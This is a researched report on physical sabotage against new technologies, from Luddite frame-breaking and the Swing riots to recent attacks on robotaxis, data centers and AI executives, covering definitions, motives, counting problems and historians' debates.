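# Physical sabotage against new technologies, from the Luddites to attacks on robotaxis and AI companies

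## What counts as sabotage of a technology

Physical sabotage against new technologies is deliberate damage to machines, vehicles, buildings or cables by people who object to a technology or to those who own it. The best-known saboteurs are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke knitting frames, looms and other machines between 1811 and 1817. Farm labourers smashed threshing machines across southern and eastern England in the Swing riots of 1830 to 1832. From 1978 the American mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, sent and planted bombs that killed three people, and small anarchist cells have since burned power lines and attacked scientists and executives. Arsonists set fire to phone masts in 2020 and 2021. The most recent targets are robotaxis (driverless cars that carry paying passengers), AI companies, and data centers, the buildings full of computers that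 companies use to train and run AI systems.

Most people who oppose a technology never break anything. They write letters, strike, sue, vote and march.

The word "sabotage" has no settled meaning. In *Sand in the gears*, Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025) reviewed its uses in military history, intelligence studies, labour relations and public administration, and found that writers disagree about whether sabotage has to be violent or secret and whether its target is property or people. They argue that a saboteur uses friction, the ordinary inefficiency of any organization, as a weapon to degrade a system from within, which would include a clerk misfiling documents on purpose. The labour movement used the word just as broadly. *Anarchism and Sabotage* (2009) repeats the sociologist Pierre Dubois's list of industrial sabotage, which includes destroying machinery, disrupting work, and stopping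 work altogether, as in a strike.

This report defines sabotage as deliberate damage to equipment or property in order to stop, punish or protest against its use. This narrower sense is more useful because a strike and a burnt machine raise very different questions. Machine-breaking is the destruction of work machinery by workers, the typical form in the Luddite and Swing years. Escalation is a move to more harmful action, from lawful protest to property damage or from property damage to attacks on people. The report covers attacks by citizens and non-state groups, not sabotage between states. By contrast, Rovner and colleagues point out that the offence of sabotage in Britain's National Security Act 2023 applies only to attacks on behalf of, or in the interests of, a foreign state. Someone who burned a phone mast on his own account would instead face a charge such as arson.

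### From protest to attacks on people

Lawful protest includes speech, petitions, marches, lawsuits and votes. In Indianapolis in early 2026, many residents loudly opposed a planned data center, and Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, notes that only one person there turned to violence. Police do not always distinguish lawful protest from violence. Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, obtained a law enforcement document showing that police scanned social media for posts against AI data centers. The First Amendment to the US constitution protects speech, so the phrase in the headline implies that the posts were legal.

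Civil disobedience is breaking a law on principle and with some self-restraint, as when a person sits down across the gate of a building site and waits for the police. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, no democratic state has a crime by that name, so prosecutors charge protesters with trespass, disturbing the peace or some other ordinary offence. The entry lists property damage among these offences, so civil disobedience can overlap with sabotage. Some philosophers classify secret or destructive acts separately as uncivil disobedience.

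Sabotage involves property damage, though not all property damage is sabotage. In February 2024, *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* (Mollman, 2024) reported that a crowd in the city's Chinatown had surrounded and burned a car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Scholars disagree about whether such acts are violence. Scheuerman, in *Property Disobedience as Protest*, observes that journalists and most scholars class politically motivated property damage as violence, and argues that they are wrong to do so. Vanderheiden, in *Eco-terrorism or Justified Resistance*, similarly argues that radical environmentalists who wreck inanimate objects are not committing terrorism, because terrorism is an attack on people.

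The distinction between damaging objects and harming people holds for an attack on an empty car, but less well for an attack on a power cable. When arsonists attacked cables in Berlin at the start of 2026, they cut off power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses, according to *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026). Losing power in January can harm people who depend on electricity for heat or medical equipment.

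In *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, Gliha and Freeman (2026) describe local officials across the United States facing threats as opposition to data centers grew, and police arresting residents at public meetings. The threats and arrests are separate matters, since a person can be disruptive enough to get arrested without threatening anybody. A threat also differs from a plot. In *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Zoschak and Keneally (2026) count something as a plot only if it includes some act of preparation, such as getting hold of a weapon.

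Attacks on people are the top rung. On 6 April 2026 a gunman fired 13 shots at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman who had backed the data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Neither Gibson nor his son was hurt. The case belongs on this rung, although the bullets hit a house, because a house at night has people in it. Zoschak and Keneally apply much the same test. They counted a man who threw a firebomb at a Homeland Security building in Nebraska, because they had reason to think he believed people were inside, but left out the burning of unoccupied New York police cars.

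Some cases are hard to classify as attacks on either machines or people. In May 2026, two men reportedly stopped a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco and smashed it with a passenger inside, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*. They may have cared only about the car, but the attack also affected the passenger.

The rungs go from least to most harmful, and people can skip some. Most stay on the lowest. A lone actor, someone who attacks without belonging to a group or taking its orders, can go straight to the top.

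### Why people attack a technology

One reason people attack a machine is that it takes away their living. The Luddites and the Swing rioters made this complaint, and it has come back in talk about AI. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, found that calls to destroy data centers before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common themes in online hostility to the centers. The group added that people's beliefs about AI's effect on jobs may matter more than the actual effect.

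Another reason is a belief that the technology endangers life. The phone-mast arsons drew on a false theory that 5G signals were connected with Covid-19. In April 2026 prosecutors accused a man of throwing a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, and Lubrano cites reports that the suspect carried a manifesto about the existential dangers of AI. Serious researchers also worry about those dangers, whereas the fear of 5G was baseless. This difference matters a great deal for public policy but little for classifying attackers, who are grouped by the danger they believed in.

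The remaining reason is mainly hostility to whatever the technology represents, which may be a disliked company, a government or a whole social order. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars were vandalized in Los Angeles during protests against federal immigration raids. The Soufan Center cites Nepal, where demonstrators set fire to a non-AI data center in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country.

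Real cases mix these reasons. Lubrano recounts that anarchists attacked Tesla dealerships in several European cities in spring 2025 because they saw the carmaker as a symbol of surveillance and of environmental harm presented as green innovation. Other people were lawfully picketing Tesla at the time over Elon Musk's role in the US government, so the same showroom could attract people with different complaints. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) distinguishes extremists whose whole aim is to destroy technology, or one type of it, from those who add hostility to technology to some other ideology. Only the first group clearly fits the term anti-technology extremism, the view that modern technology as a system must be destroyed, by violence if necessary. According to Lubrano, its adherents see that system as a threat to both humanity and the planet,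 a view that combines several of these reasons.

Distinguishing between saboteurs' reasons helps in deciding how to respond. A wage agreement might have satisfied a framework knitter, but it would have done nothing for someone who damaged a Waymo because of immigration raids.

### Why the attacks are hard to count

Nobody has a good count of attacks on technology. Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, wrote in May 2026 that no comprehensive database of anti-technology terrorism exists, and called for one a month later in *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026). Existing databases already include some of the incidents, but classify them as "left-wing", "anarchist", "radical environmentalist" or "right-wing". Researchers have often classed even Kaczynski as an environmentalist. Lubrano wants them to recode these cases.

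Recoding would help only with the incidents in those databases, which were compiled to answer other questions. Zoschak and Keneally list 74 attacks and plots in the United States in 2025. They define an attack as premeditated violence meant to kill or seriously injure, and leave out property crime and spontaneous violence at protests. These rules would exclude the attack on the car in Chinatown and almost all the frame-breaking of 1811. *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025), from the Washington research institute CSIS, covers a longer period, with 750 terrorist attacks and plots from 1994 to July 2025, and includes some arson against empty buildings. But CSIS sorts attacks by ideology. Its definition of left-wing terrorism includes environmental causes and its definition of right-wing terrorism includes belief in the QAnon conspiracy theory, and neither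 mentions hostility to technology.

Motive can also be hard to establish. Zoschak and Keneally could not identify one in 32 of their 74 incidents, or 43 percent. In some the public record was too thin, and in others the suspect's ideas were jumbled or contradictory. These were cases of serious violence, which attract detectives and reporters, so the share without a known motive is presumably higher for incidents like a damaged sensor on a parked car.

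Trends are uncertain too. The ISD total rose 27 percent from 2024 to 2025, but the researchers warn that some of the rise may come from improvements to their system for finding incidents. CSIS thinks its figures miss many foiled plots because police do not always make them public.

Ordinary vandalism of robotaxis is easily mistaken for political attack. In August 2025 the SF District Attorney announced charges against a man for allegedly damaging Waymo cars in San Francisco, one of them with a passenger aboard. According to prosecutors he was yelling incoherently. He may have been angry at automation, but it seems more likely that he was in a bad state and happened to be near the cars. The Chinatown crowd burned its robotaxi during Lunar New Year celebrations, months after an accident had forced the rival company Cruise off the roads, and we can't tell from the wreck which of those facts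 mattered. Other attackers state their motives. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, reported graffiti at the scene calling on people to burn the data centers. Any count of political attacks will therefore be skewed toward attackers who leave a message.

A single prolific offender can also distort a count. The OECD's *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024) records the case of a man whom San Francisco prosecutors charged for damage he allegedly did on three days. His case would add 17 to a count of attacks but only one to a count of attackers.

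Even a perfect count would need a denominator. Take an invented figure of 100 attacks on Waymo cars. The company reportedly recalled 3,871 driving systems over a fault, according to the AI Incident Database, which gives a rough idea of the size of its fleet. Measured per machine, 100 attacks would be one for every 39 cars, which sounds like a siege. Waymo had also passed 10 million paid rides by the end of May 2025, by Fortune's account, so the same 100 attacks would be one for every 100,000 rides. If the average ride were five miles, that would be one attack per 500,000 miles. (The fleet and ride figures come from different dates, so the sums show only the scale of the difference.)

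Counting attacks per mile instead of in total can reverse a trend. If attacks on robotaxis double from 100 to 200 while the cars drive ten times as far, attacks per mile fall by 80 percent. A repair manager will care about the total because it determines the workload, while a passenger will care about the rate.

Attackers are rare among a technology's opponents. If 5,000 people in a city object to a data center and one of them shoots at a councilman, the rate is one in 5,000, and police files on every objector would include 4,999 people who did nothing like that. This is the base-rate problem: so few of the people who share a grievance (a harm, real or perceived, that they blame on someone or something) become attackers that the grievance alone is almost useless for identifying them. Two cases do not make a trend either, and the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data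 Center Challenge* cautions that the Indianapolis shooting and the attack on Altman's home, both still before the courts when it appeared, do not by themselves establish a unified movement.

### The main episodes

The table lists the main episodes by starting date. Most entries on bombers, anarchist cells and the events of 2025 and 2026 follow Lubrano.

| Dates | Place | Target | Who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
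| 1811–1817 | English Midlands and North | Knitting frames, shearing frames, power looms | Textile workers (Luddites) |
| 1830–1832 | Southern and eastern England | Threshing machines | Farm labourers (Swing rioters) |
| 1978–1996 | United States | Scientists and executives | Theodore Kaczynski, alone |
| 1980–1983 | France | Computers and computer companies | CLODO, a clandestine group |
| 2011–2017 | Mexico and Chile | Scientists, a mining executive | Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, an eco-extremist network |
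| 2011–2026 | Germany | Power lines, railways, a Tesla factory | Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network |
| 2012 | Genoa, Italy | Head of a nuclear engineering company | Informal Anarchist Federation |
| 2018–2026 | Arizona and California | Self-driving cars | Individuals and crowds |
| 2020–2021 | Britain, the Netherlands and elsewhere | Phone masts | Individuals, some of them believers in a link between 5G and Covid-19 |
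| November 2025 | Meudon, France | Building site of an AI data center | An anarchist cell |
| April 2026 | Indianapolis | Home of a councilman who backed a data center | A gunman |
| April 2026 | San Francisco | Home of OpenAI's chief executive | One man, as prosecutors allege |

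## The Luddites, 1811 to 1817

The Luddites took their name from Ned Lud, a framework knitter's apprentice who may never have existed. As the historian Adrian Randall recounts the story, when Lud was told to "square his needles", meaning adjust his stocking frame, he flattened the works with a hammer. By 1812, men in several counties were signing letters as Ned, General or King Ludd.

The attacks were closer to three local campaigns in three trades than to one movement, though the government dealt with them as one. The campaigns had some contact with each other. *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, by the historian Carl Griffin, mentions a letter from the "secretary" of a senior General Ludd at Nottingham to a junior General Ludd at Huddersfield, which a magistrate's spy seized.

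### Three trades and their machines

Framework knitters, or stockingers, worked in and around Nottingham, Leicester and Derby. They made stockings on the stocking frame, a hand-worked knitting machine that the trade had used for about two centuries. Most knitters rented their frames from hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work and sold the stockings, so a hosier could cut a knitter's income by paying less per piece or charging more rent.

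Hosiers had also found cheaper ways to make stockings. Instead of knitting each stocking to shape, workers made broad sheets of material on wide frames, then cut them up and sewed them into flimsy, cheap stockings called "cut-ups". Some hosiers took on "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship required by law, and some paid in goods instead of cash. In a letter of February 1812, printed in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, the magistrate Robert Baker explained how this lowered everyone's pay. He wrote that in many places a fifth of the frame workers had no work, so some hosiers could offer them jobs at lower rates. Hosiers who still paid the full rate were then undersold in London.

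Croppers in the West Riding of Yorkshire finished woollen cloth. They trimmed its raised surface, the nap, with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, a job that took years to learn. According to Kevin Binfield's *Luddites and Luddism* (2004), two machines threatened them: the gig mill, which raised the nap, and the shearing frame, which cut it. The shearing frame did worse work than a good cropper but needed far less skill.

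Cotton weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire worked handlooms. Factory owners were bringing in steam-powered looms, which drove down what a skilled weaver could charge just as food prices were rising.

Many Luddites, particularly the knitters, objected more to how employers used machines than to the machines themselves. When a group wrecked a hosier's house at Bulwell in November 1811, they smashed every wide frame and left the standard ones alone. Baker thought resentment of the hosiers who underpaid was the "leading feature" of the attacks, and noted that raiders at Clifton carefully returned some cloth they had taken the day before. In one song, quoted in Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, Luddites asked for "full fashioned work at the old fashioned price".

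Some attacks do not fit neatly into a distinction between fair and unfair employers. In January 1812 armed men in masks broke five frames in George Ball's workshop at Lenton, and the reward poster carried a statement from his workmen that they had no complaint about their pay. Ball had an obvious interest in printing such a statement, but Baker also admitted that he could find no motive for some attacks. The distinction also works less well for croppers. A knitter could accept a standard frame at a fair rate, whereas a shearing frame did the work a cropper was paid for, however the owner treated him.

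### Petitions, statutes and bargaining

These workers could appeal to old laws. The knitters relied on a charter that Charles II had granted to the Company of Framework Knitters in 1663. According to Binfield, it allowed the Company to inspect work, license apprentices and prosecute people who sold bad goods or undercut prices. The Company was still using the charter in 1808, when it won a case against a man who had set up shop without being a freeman of the trade. Woollen workers could cite Tudor statutes that banned the gig mill and limited the number of looms a weaver could own.

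Parliament repealed both of those statutes in 1809. The Gloucestershire weavers, whose society had 3,000 members, had campaigned for stronger apprenticeship rules but got weaker ones. Cotton weavers demanded a legal minimum wage, but Parliament rejected a bill for one in 1808, and Griffin mentions a petition with supposedly more than 130,000 signatures that achieved nothing. Troops broke up mass meetings of weavers in Manchester and shot two men dead. A strike then won a 20 percent pay rise, which the weavers lost when trade slackened late in 1810.

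Strikes were also legally dangerous, since the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned unions. In theory the Acts applied to employers who colluded as well, but Gravener Henson, a leader of the Nottingham knitters, tried to prosecute four hosiers under them in 1811 and failed. That December knitters and hosiers negotiated in public, partly through the two Nottingham newspapers, but the hosiers did not restore earlier rates and rents. In 1812 Henson began asking Parliament to regulate the trade, again without success.

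The belief that lawful remedies were no longer available was therefore largely accurate, but that belief alone was not enough to produce violence. The weavers of Royton, near Manchester, issued a handbill in May 1808, just after the minimum-wage bill failed. They described the same distress as everyone else, blamed the war, refused to support "any illegal measure" and advised the strikers to go back to work.

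### From hostages to murder

The knitters' first sabotage was fairly mild. In February and early March 1811 they broke into workshops at Arnold, a village near Nottingham, and disabled knitting frames by removing the jack wires. They left the wires in local churches, to be returned when the hosiers changed their conduct.

The hosiers did not give way. On 11 March a large crowd of knitters gathered in Nottingham's market place to complain. Magistrates dispersed them, and that night some of them broke about 60 frames at Arnold. Small disguised groups made attacks in other villages over the next fortnight. A public meeting on 26 March condemned the attacks but resolved to raise piece rates to their previous level. By late April the district was quiet.

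In the autumn the harvest was bad, trade was worse and hosiers were using more wide frames. Threatening letters arrived first, then the frame-breaking resumed. During an attack at Bulwell on 10 November, the defenders shot one of the attackers dead, but the others forced their way in. After that, raids became larger and more frequent, and many took place in daylight. By the end of the month they had spread to Derbyshire and Leicestershire.

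A commonly quoted figure is that nearly 1,000 frames were broken in the first three months. This cannot refer to the three months from March 1811, because the attacks had largely stopped by late April, but it is plausible for the following winter. Lord Byron, who visited Nottinghamshire that winter, was told that 40 frames had been broken the evening before he left, and 25 such nights would make 1,000. However, nobody kept a register, and that night may have been unusually bad.

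The size of the crowds is even less certain. In November officials in the Midlands wrote to the Home Office that 2,000 men, many of them armed, were roaming the county, but they were asking for soldiers at the time. The National Archives puts the biggest Luddite actions at about 100 men, while Griffin describes some 300 attacking one Yorkshire mill. Witnesses were usually frightened and estimating in the dark.

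Secrecy held remarkably well, even though hosiers and town officials raised £2,000 for rewards. On 23 December someone replied with *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* (held by The National Archives), which threatened to kill informers and any constable who made enquiries. Fear cannot have been the only reason for the silence. Eric Hobsbawm (1952) points out in *The machine breakers* that nobody denounced a single Luddite in Nottinghamshire, although plenty of small masters must have known who had broken their frames.

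The Yorkshire croppers started breaking shearing frames near Huddersfield on 22 February 1812. The magistrate Joseph Radcliffe wrote that the rioters "suddenly break the machines & depart", in a letter reproduced on the website Luddite Bicentenary (2012). In March about 30 men with blackened faces entered a cloth dresser's house at Linthwaite, asked for guns, broke his tools and threatened to blow up the premises if he replaced them. Within weeks the croppers had broken, or the owners had disabled, most of the frames in smaller workshops around Huddersfield and Leeds, which left the big mills as the remaining targets.

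On 9 April a crowd of 300 wrecked Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury. A few nights later another force attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds. Cartwright had been living in the building since February to guard it, and he had soldiers inside. They fought off the attack and killed two Luddites.

The croppers then decided to kill the owners of the large mills. Cartwright survived an attempt. On 28 April four men ambushed William Horsfall, a mill owner from Marsden, as he rode home from Huddersfield market, and George Mellor shot him. Horsfall had reportedly said he would ride up to his saddle in Luddite blood. Griffin attributes the plan to rage at the deaths at Rawfolds, and the timing supports him. The croppers may also have chosen the owners because they were easier to attack than well-defended mills. After the killing the Luddites turned to raiding houses for weapons.

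In Lancashire and Cheshire, machine-breaking mixed with food riots. On 13 April spinners, coal miners and carters rioted over food at Macclesfield, and within a day the same people were breaking looms at a steam-powered factory at Edgley. In late April a crowd gathered at Westhoughton, near Bolton, where a mill used power looms. Cavalry came, found everything calm and went back to their quarters. The crowd then burned the mill down. A local account from the 1850s blames government spies for inciting the attack, and some researchers think this likely.

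### Parliament, soldiers and the gallows

Judges could already transport frame-breakers to a penal colony for up to 14 years when, in February 1812, the government proposed hanging them. In the Lords debate on the Frame-Breaking Bill on 27 February, recorded in Hansard, Lord Liverpool argued that fear of hanging would deter people from breaking frames. He said a second part of the bill, which required householders to report any frames broken in their homes, would make it easier to catch those who weren't deterred.

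Byron, making his first speech in the Lords, replied that men who were starving and had already faced bayonets would not fear the gallows. He had watched soldiers march from village to village and arrive after the damage was done. He also doubted that anyone would testify, since people who would not give up a neighbour to be transported were unlikely to give him up to be hanged. Lord Holland said that the prospect of the bill had already made detection harder, and Lord Lauderdale recalled that Parliament had dropped the death penalty for smuggling because juries would not convict. Lord Grenville objected that nobody had used the 14-year penalty in the twenty years it had been available.

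Some opponents of the bill disagreed with the knitters about machines. Lauderdale agreed with the Lord Chancellor that machinery benefited the workers and that they had misunderstood their own interests, but he wanted an inquiry into trade policy first. The Lords voted 32 to 17 against adjourning, and the bill became law on 20 March.

The Act may not have deterred anyone. The Midlands attacks were already fading when it passed, and the worst violence of the year came afterwards, in Yorkshire and Lancashire. But the Act covered only stocking and lace frames, not the shearing frames and power looms of the North. Judges seem never to have based a death sentence on it, preferring older laws. Parliament replaced the death penalty with transportation for life from 1814 and restored the death penalty in 1817.

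Soldiers mattered more, and Hobsbawm puts the number deployed against the Luddites at 12,000, more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Both numbers may be right, but the comparison exaggerates the military response, because most of the 12,000 were militia or part-time cavalry rather than regular troops. The government also used spies and offered royal pardons to men who swore an oath of loyalty.

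The courts hanged four men for burning the Westhoughton mill and transported nine, but acquitted dozens of others at Lancaster. In January 1813 the government put more than 60 men on trial at York, some of whom had no connection with the Luddites. Thirty went free. Benjamin Walker, one of the four men who ambushed Horsfall, testified against the other three, who were hanged. The National Archives counts 17 executions in 1813. Some accounts say that 60 or 70 Luddites were hanged while the Frame-Breaking Act was in force, about three times the 21 deaths given here. The higher totals may include food rioters and people convicted of ordinary robbery, and would need a list of names to support them.

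Attacks flared up again in the Midlands in 1814 and 1816. The last large one was at Loughborough on 28 June 1816, when sixteen men destroyed more than fifty lace frames at John Heathcoat's factory. The firm had just cut wages by a third, according to Katrina Navickas's *Loughborough Luddism and the Pentrich Rising*. The Pentrich rising of June 1817, led by the unemployed stockinger Jeremiah Brandreth, was an attempt at political revolt unrelated to machinery, though it is sometimes described as the end of Luddism.

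### What historians disagree about

Few historians now believe that the Luddites were simply afraid of technology. They disagree about what the violence was for.

Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". He argued that strikes were hard for knitters to organize and easy for hosiers to break, because knitters worked in small groups across many villages and had no strike funds, but strike-breakers could not work a smashed frame. His best evidence is the many earlier disputes in which workers destroyed property without being hostile to machines. Weavers in the West of England were threatening to burn their employers' cloth by 1718, and Northumberland miners won a large rise in the 1740s after burning pit-head machinery. He also quotes the town clerk of Nottingham, who wrote in 1814 that breaking frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce hosiers who rented them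 out.

This explains the Midlands well but is less convincing for Yorkshire, where the croppers wanted the machines gone altogether. Matthew Roberts's *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire Framework Knitters* (2017) complicates it even for Nottinghamshire. By Griffin's account, Roberts found that union organization and appeals to the law belonged to Nottingham town and were not central in the villages, where most of the frames were broken, so it isn't always clear who was bargaining there.

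In *The Making of the English Working Class*, E. P. Thompson (1963) wrote that he wanted to rescue the stockinger and the cropper from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He saw Luddism as the moment when the state abandoned the old laws that protected workers and imposed the free market on them against their will. He also placed it within a growing working-class movement with revolutionary elements. The repeals of 1809 support his account of the state's role. His evidence for the revolutionary elements came from Home Office files and the papers of Radcliffe and Earl Fitzwilliam, the Crown's chief representative in the West Riding. A Yorkshire leaflet that Binfield quotes does call on croppers, weavers and the public to take up arms and bring down "all Nobles and Tyrants".

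Much of the evidence about oaths and secret armies came from informers, who were paid for alarming news or hoped to avoid prison. Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts* reprints a typical account, from a man who went to collect a debt near Barnsley in June 1812 and was offered a look at a Luddite and the text of an oath. Fitzwilliam wrote to the Home Secretary that July (*Report of Luddite activity in Yorkshire, 1812*) that he was confident the country was not in the alarming state people supposed, though he had no doubt that men were combining to do mischief. Malcolm Thomis, in *The Luddites* (1970), relied more on cautious officials like Fitzwilliam and found a smaller movement, especially in Lancashire. My reading of these records differs from both only in emphasis: oaths and arms raids happened, but an organized plan for revolution remains unproven.

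Binfield argues that hunger and war drove the attacks more than the machines themselves did. Britain's Orders in Council, which restricted trade with Napoleonic Europe, had cut off export markets while bad harvests pushed up the price of bread, and machines were the easiest target. His main evidence is that the attacks died down after the government withdrew the Orders and food prices eased, even though the machines were still there. In 1808, the Royton weavers had also blamed the war. However, the army, spies, trials and some wage concessions came in the same period, so the timing can't show which factor mattered most. Hunger also affected many trades whose workers never broke machines, so it seems to explain why the attacks came in 1811 and 1812 better than it explains the choice of targets.

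The journalist Brian Merchant, in *Blood in the Machine* (2023), returns to the question of who controls machines and who profits from them. He portrays the Luddites as people who understood the technology and fought the entrepreneurs who were using it to degrade their work, and he compares those entrepreneurs with today's technology companies. He tells the story largely through individuals, including George Mellor. The pattern of spared and broken frames is good evidence for his view of the knitters. Individual lives are weaker evidence about thousands of anonymous people, and Mellor was hardly typical, since he killed a man.

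### The power-loom riots of 1826

Cotton weavers fought the power loom again a decade later, when it had spread much further. In 1792 a Lancashire handloom weaver could expect six shillings a day. By 1826 he earned less than that in a week of sixteen-hour days, while the price of bread, cheese and meat had almost doubled. If he worked six days a week in both years, his wages bought about a twelfth as much food in 1826. In Bolton, 1,500 of the 6,000 handloom weavers had no work.

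Rioting began at Accrington on 24 April and lasted three days. Crowds attacked 21 mills and destroyed more than 1,000 power looms. Thomas Duckworth, a young weaver, recalled that soldiers met his group on the first day, handed over their own sandwiches and left. He said the weavers then held a meeting to decide whether to break the looms. On the third day, at Chatterton, troops fired on a crowd of 3,000 and killed six people. The men arrested at Blackburn included a butcher, a farmer and even some power-loom weavers. Magistrates ended the riots by having about 20 ringleaders seized at night.

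Some manufacturers then agreed to pay a standard rate, which they admitted was a starvation wage. Competitors who ignored the agreement undercut them, much as the cheap hosiers had undercut the honest ones in Nottingham. The manufacturers themselves then asked the government for a legal minimum wage. William Huskisson, President of the Board of Trade, refused, calling the proposal "a vain and hazardous attempt" to put the law between labourer and employer.

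## The Swing riots, 1830 to 1832

The Swing riots were the largest wave of unrest in nineteenth-century England. Besides breaking threshing machines, farm labourers burned barns and corn stacks and demanded higher wages, mostly in the last months of 1830. Some of the threatening letters to farmers were signed "Captain Swing", a mythical leader like Ned Lud. Historians have listed the place and date of almost every reported incident, and economists have used those lists to estimate how much of the violence the machines caused and how much of it spread from village to village.

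### Threshing as winter work

Threshing loosens the grain of harvested corn from its husks. Labourers did it by hand in barns, swinging a flail overhead. The work was exhausting, but it came in the months when farms had little other work. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) cites an estimate that threshing supplied up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. It also repeats the account of a Canterbury landowner whose parish had 23 barns and no threshing machines, and where at least fifteen men could find threshing work until May.

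Andrew Meikle invented the first threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, but after 1810 prices fell and many more farmers bought them. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-driven one about tenfold. In the Canterbury landowner's parish, a horse-driven machine could have reduced fifteen jobs to three. Farmers could also give the remaining work to women and boys, so the machine created no skilled jobs for the men it replaced.

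Its effect shows in a survey of rural unemployment from 1834. On average, unemployment was 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer, and where threshing machines had spread the gap was 7.6 points. (The published article gives these two figures as winter unemployment rates. Its own summary statistics put average winter unemployment at 12.8 percent, however, and Voth and Caprettini (2017), in *Rage Against the Machines*, the discussion paper that preceded the article, describe them as a gap.)

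Landowners had also enclosed much of the common land where poor families used to keep a cow or a few sheep, and the harvest of 1829 failed. Under the Poor Laws, each parish, the smallest unit of local government, had to support its own poor but owed nothing to newcomers, so a man who left to look for work elsewhere risked losing the only help he could count on.

### From Kent to the rest of England

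Historians used to date the start of the riots to 28 August 1830, when a gang smashed a threshing machine at Lower Hardres in Kent. Carl Griffin has since shown that rioting began four days earlier at Elham, also in Kent. It is unclear why the riots began there, since Kent's labourers were no worse off than those in other corn-growing counties.

The riots stayed largely within Kent until the end of October. In November they spread quickly through the corn-growing south-east, the Midlands and East Anglia, peaking late in the month. From December, scattered incidents reached the rest of England. The riots were almost over by February 1831, although some unrest continued into 1832.

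Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé listed 1,475 incidents in their book *Captain Swing* (1969), and a team of local historians later added 1,642, which makes more than 3,000 across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines between August and December 1830 alone. Aidt, Leon and Satchell (2017), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, a working paper, give the number of incidents of each common type:

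| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Arson and attempted arson | 1,360 |
| Breaking threshing machines | 538 |
| Breaking other machines | 82 |
| Wage riots | 289 |
| Threatening letters | 270 |
| Robbery | 254 |
| Rescue of prisoners | 102 |
| Maiming animals | 74 |
| Riots over tithes (church taxes) | 67 |
| Damage to crops, fences and the like | 32 |

Machine-breaking makes up only a fifth of the total, and arson more than two fifths. One or two people could burn a corn stack at night, whereas a wage riot often brought together several hundred labourers. The labourers mainly wanted higher pay, more work, and an end to mixing poor relief with wages. Many farmers agreed to a minimum wage. Like the Nottinghamshire knitters, the labourers damaged property to bargain, though they also wanted the threshing machines gone.

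The authorities were slow to react. Local magistrates, usually landowners or clergymen, had to rely on volunteers. Many volunteers were reluctant to serve, and some sympathized with the rioters. Magistrates in Norfolk tended to make concessions, while those in Hampshire and Wiltshire used force. The Duke of Wellington's Tory government worried most about London. It placed 7,000 troops around the city and hurriedly filled the moat of the Tower.

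Wellington's government fell in November, and Lord Melbourne became Home Secretary in the new Whig administration. He offered a £500 reward for bringing rioters to justice, and by December about 2,000 people were under arrest. It is unclear how much this helped end the riots. They were peaking as the government changed, most parishes had few machines left to break or barns to burn, and farm work resumed in spring. The Peel Web, a history website, suggests that the unrest probably ended on its own.

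### Trials and sentences

The courts held 1,976 trials and passed 252 death sentences. Caprettini and Voth attribute all 252 to a special commission, the panel of judges that the new government sent into the worst-affected counties. But The Peel Web gives the same number for all the trials, so the figure probably includes sentences from the ordinary courts too.

According to Executed Today's *1832*, the authorities hanged 19 of the condemned, about one in thirteen, and commuted the other death sentences to transportation. The number of hangings was close to the 21 Luddite executions, although there were far more Swing trials. The University of Warwick's *Captain Swing* records 101 death sentences and three executions in Hampshire.

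Transportation to Australia was a more common punishment than hanging. Beckett, in *Swing riots*, counts 481 people transported and more than 700 imprisoned, while the Warwick account gives 447 transported. The higher figure may include men who were sentenced but never put on a ship. The hangings, though few, left a strong impression. The novelist Thomas Hardy, who was born in Dorset in 1840, recalled that his father had seen four men, one of them eighteen, hanged merely for being with others who had set fire to a corn stack.

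### Did the machines cause the riots?

Older accounts of the riots list hunger, low wages, enclosure and the Poor Laws as causes, along with the threshing machine. To measure how much the machine contributed, Caprettini and Voth first had to work out where the machines were, because nobody had kept a register.

The researchers searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published between January 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. Some offered a farm for sale or rent with a machine included, and others came from manufacturers who named their customers. They added the machines mentioned in a series of county farming surveys, then compared the result with the list of riots in 9,674 parishes.

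Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6 percent of those without one. But only about one parish in twenty had a recorded machine, so roughly nine in ten of the parishes that rioted had none on record, either because the newspapers had missed their machines or because people there were rioting about something else.

Caprettini and Voth compared parishes while allowing for population density, the share of farm workers, the ratio of men to women, and the distance to Elham and to the nearest newspaper town. Each recorded machine was associated with 0.39 additional riots, or 0.35 when they also allowed for differences between regions, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish. In the discussion paper, they report that parishes with more machines also had more unrest of other kinds, so the machines seem to have provoked unrest beyond machine-breaking.

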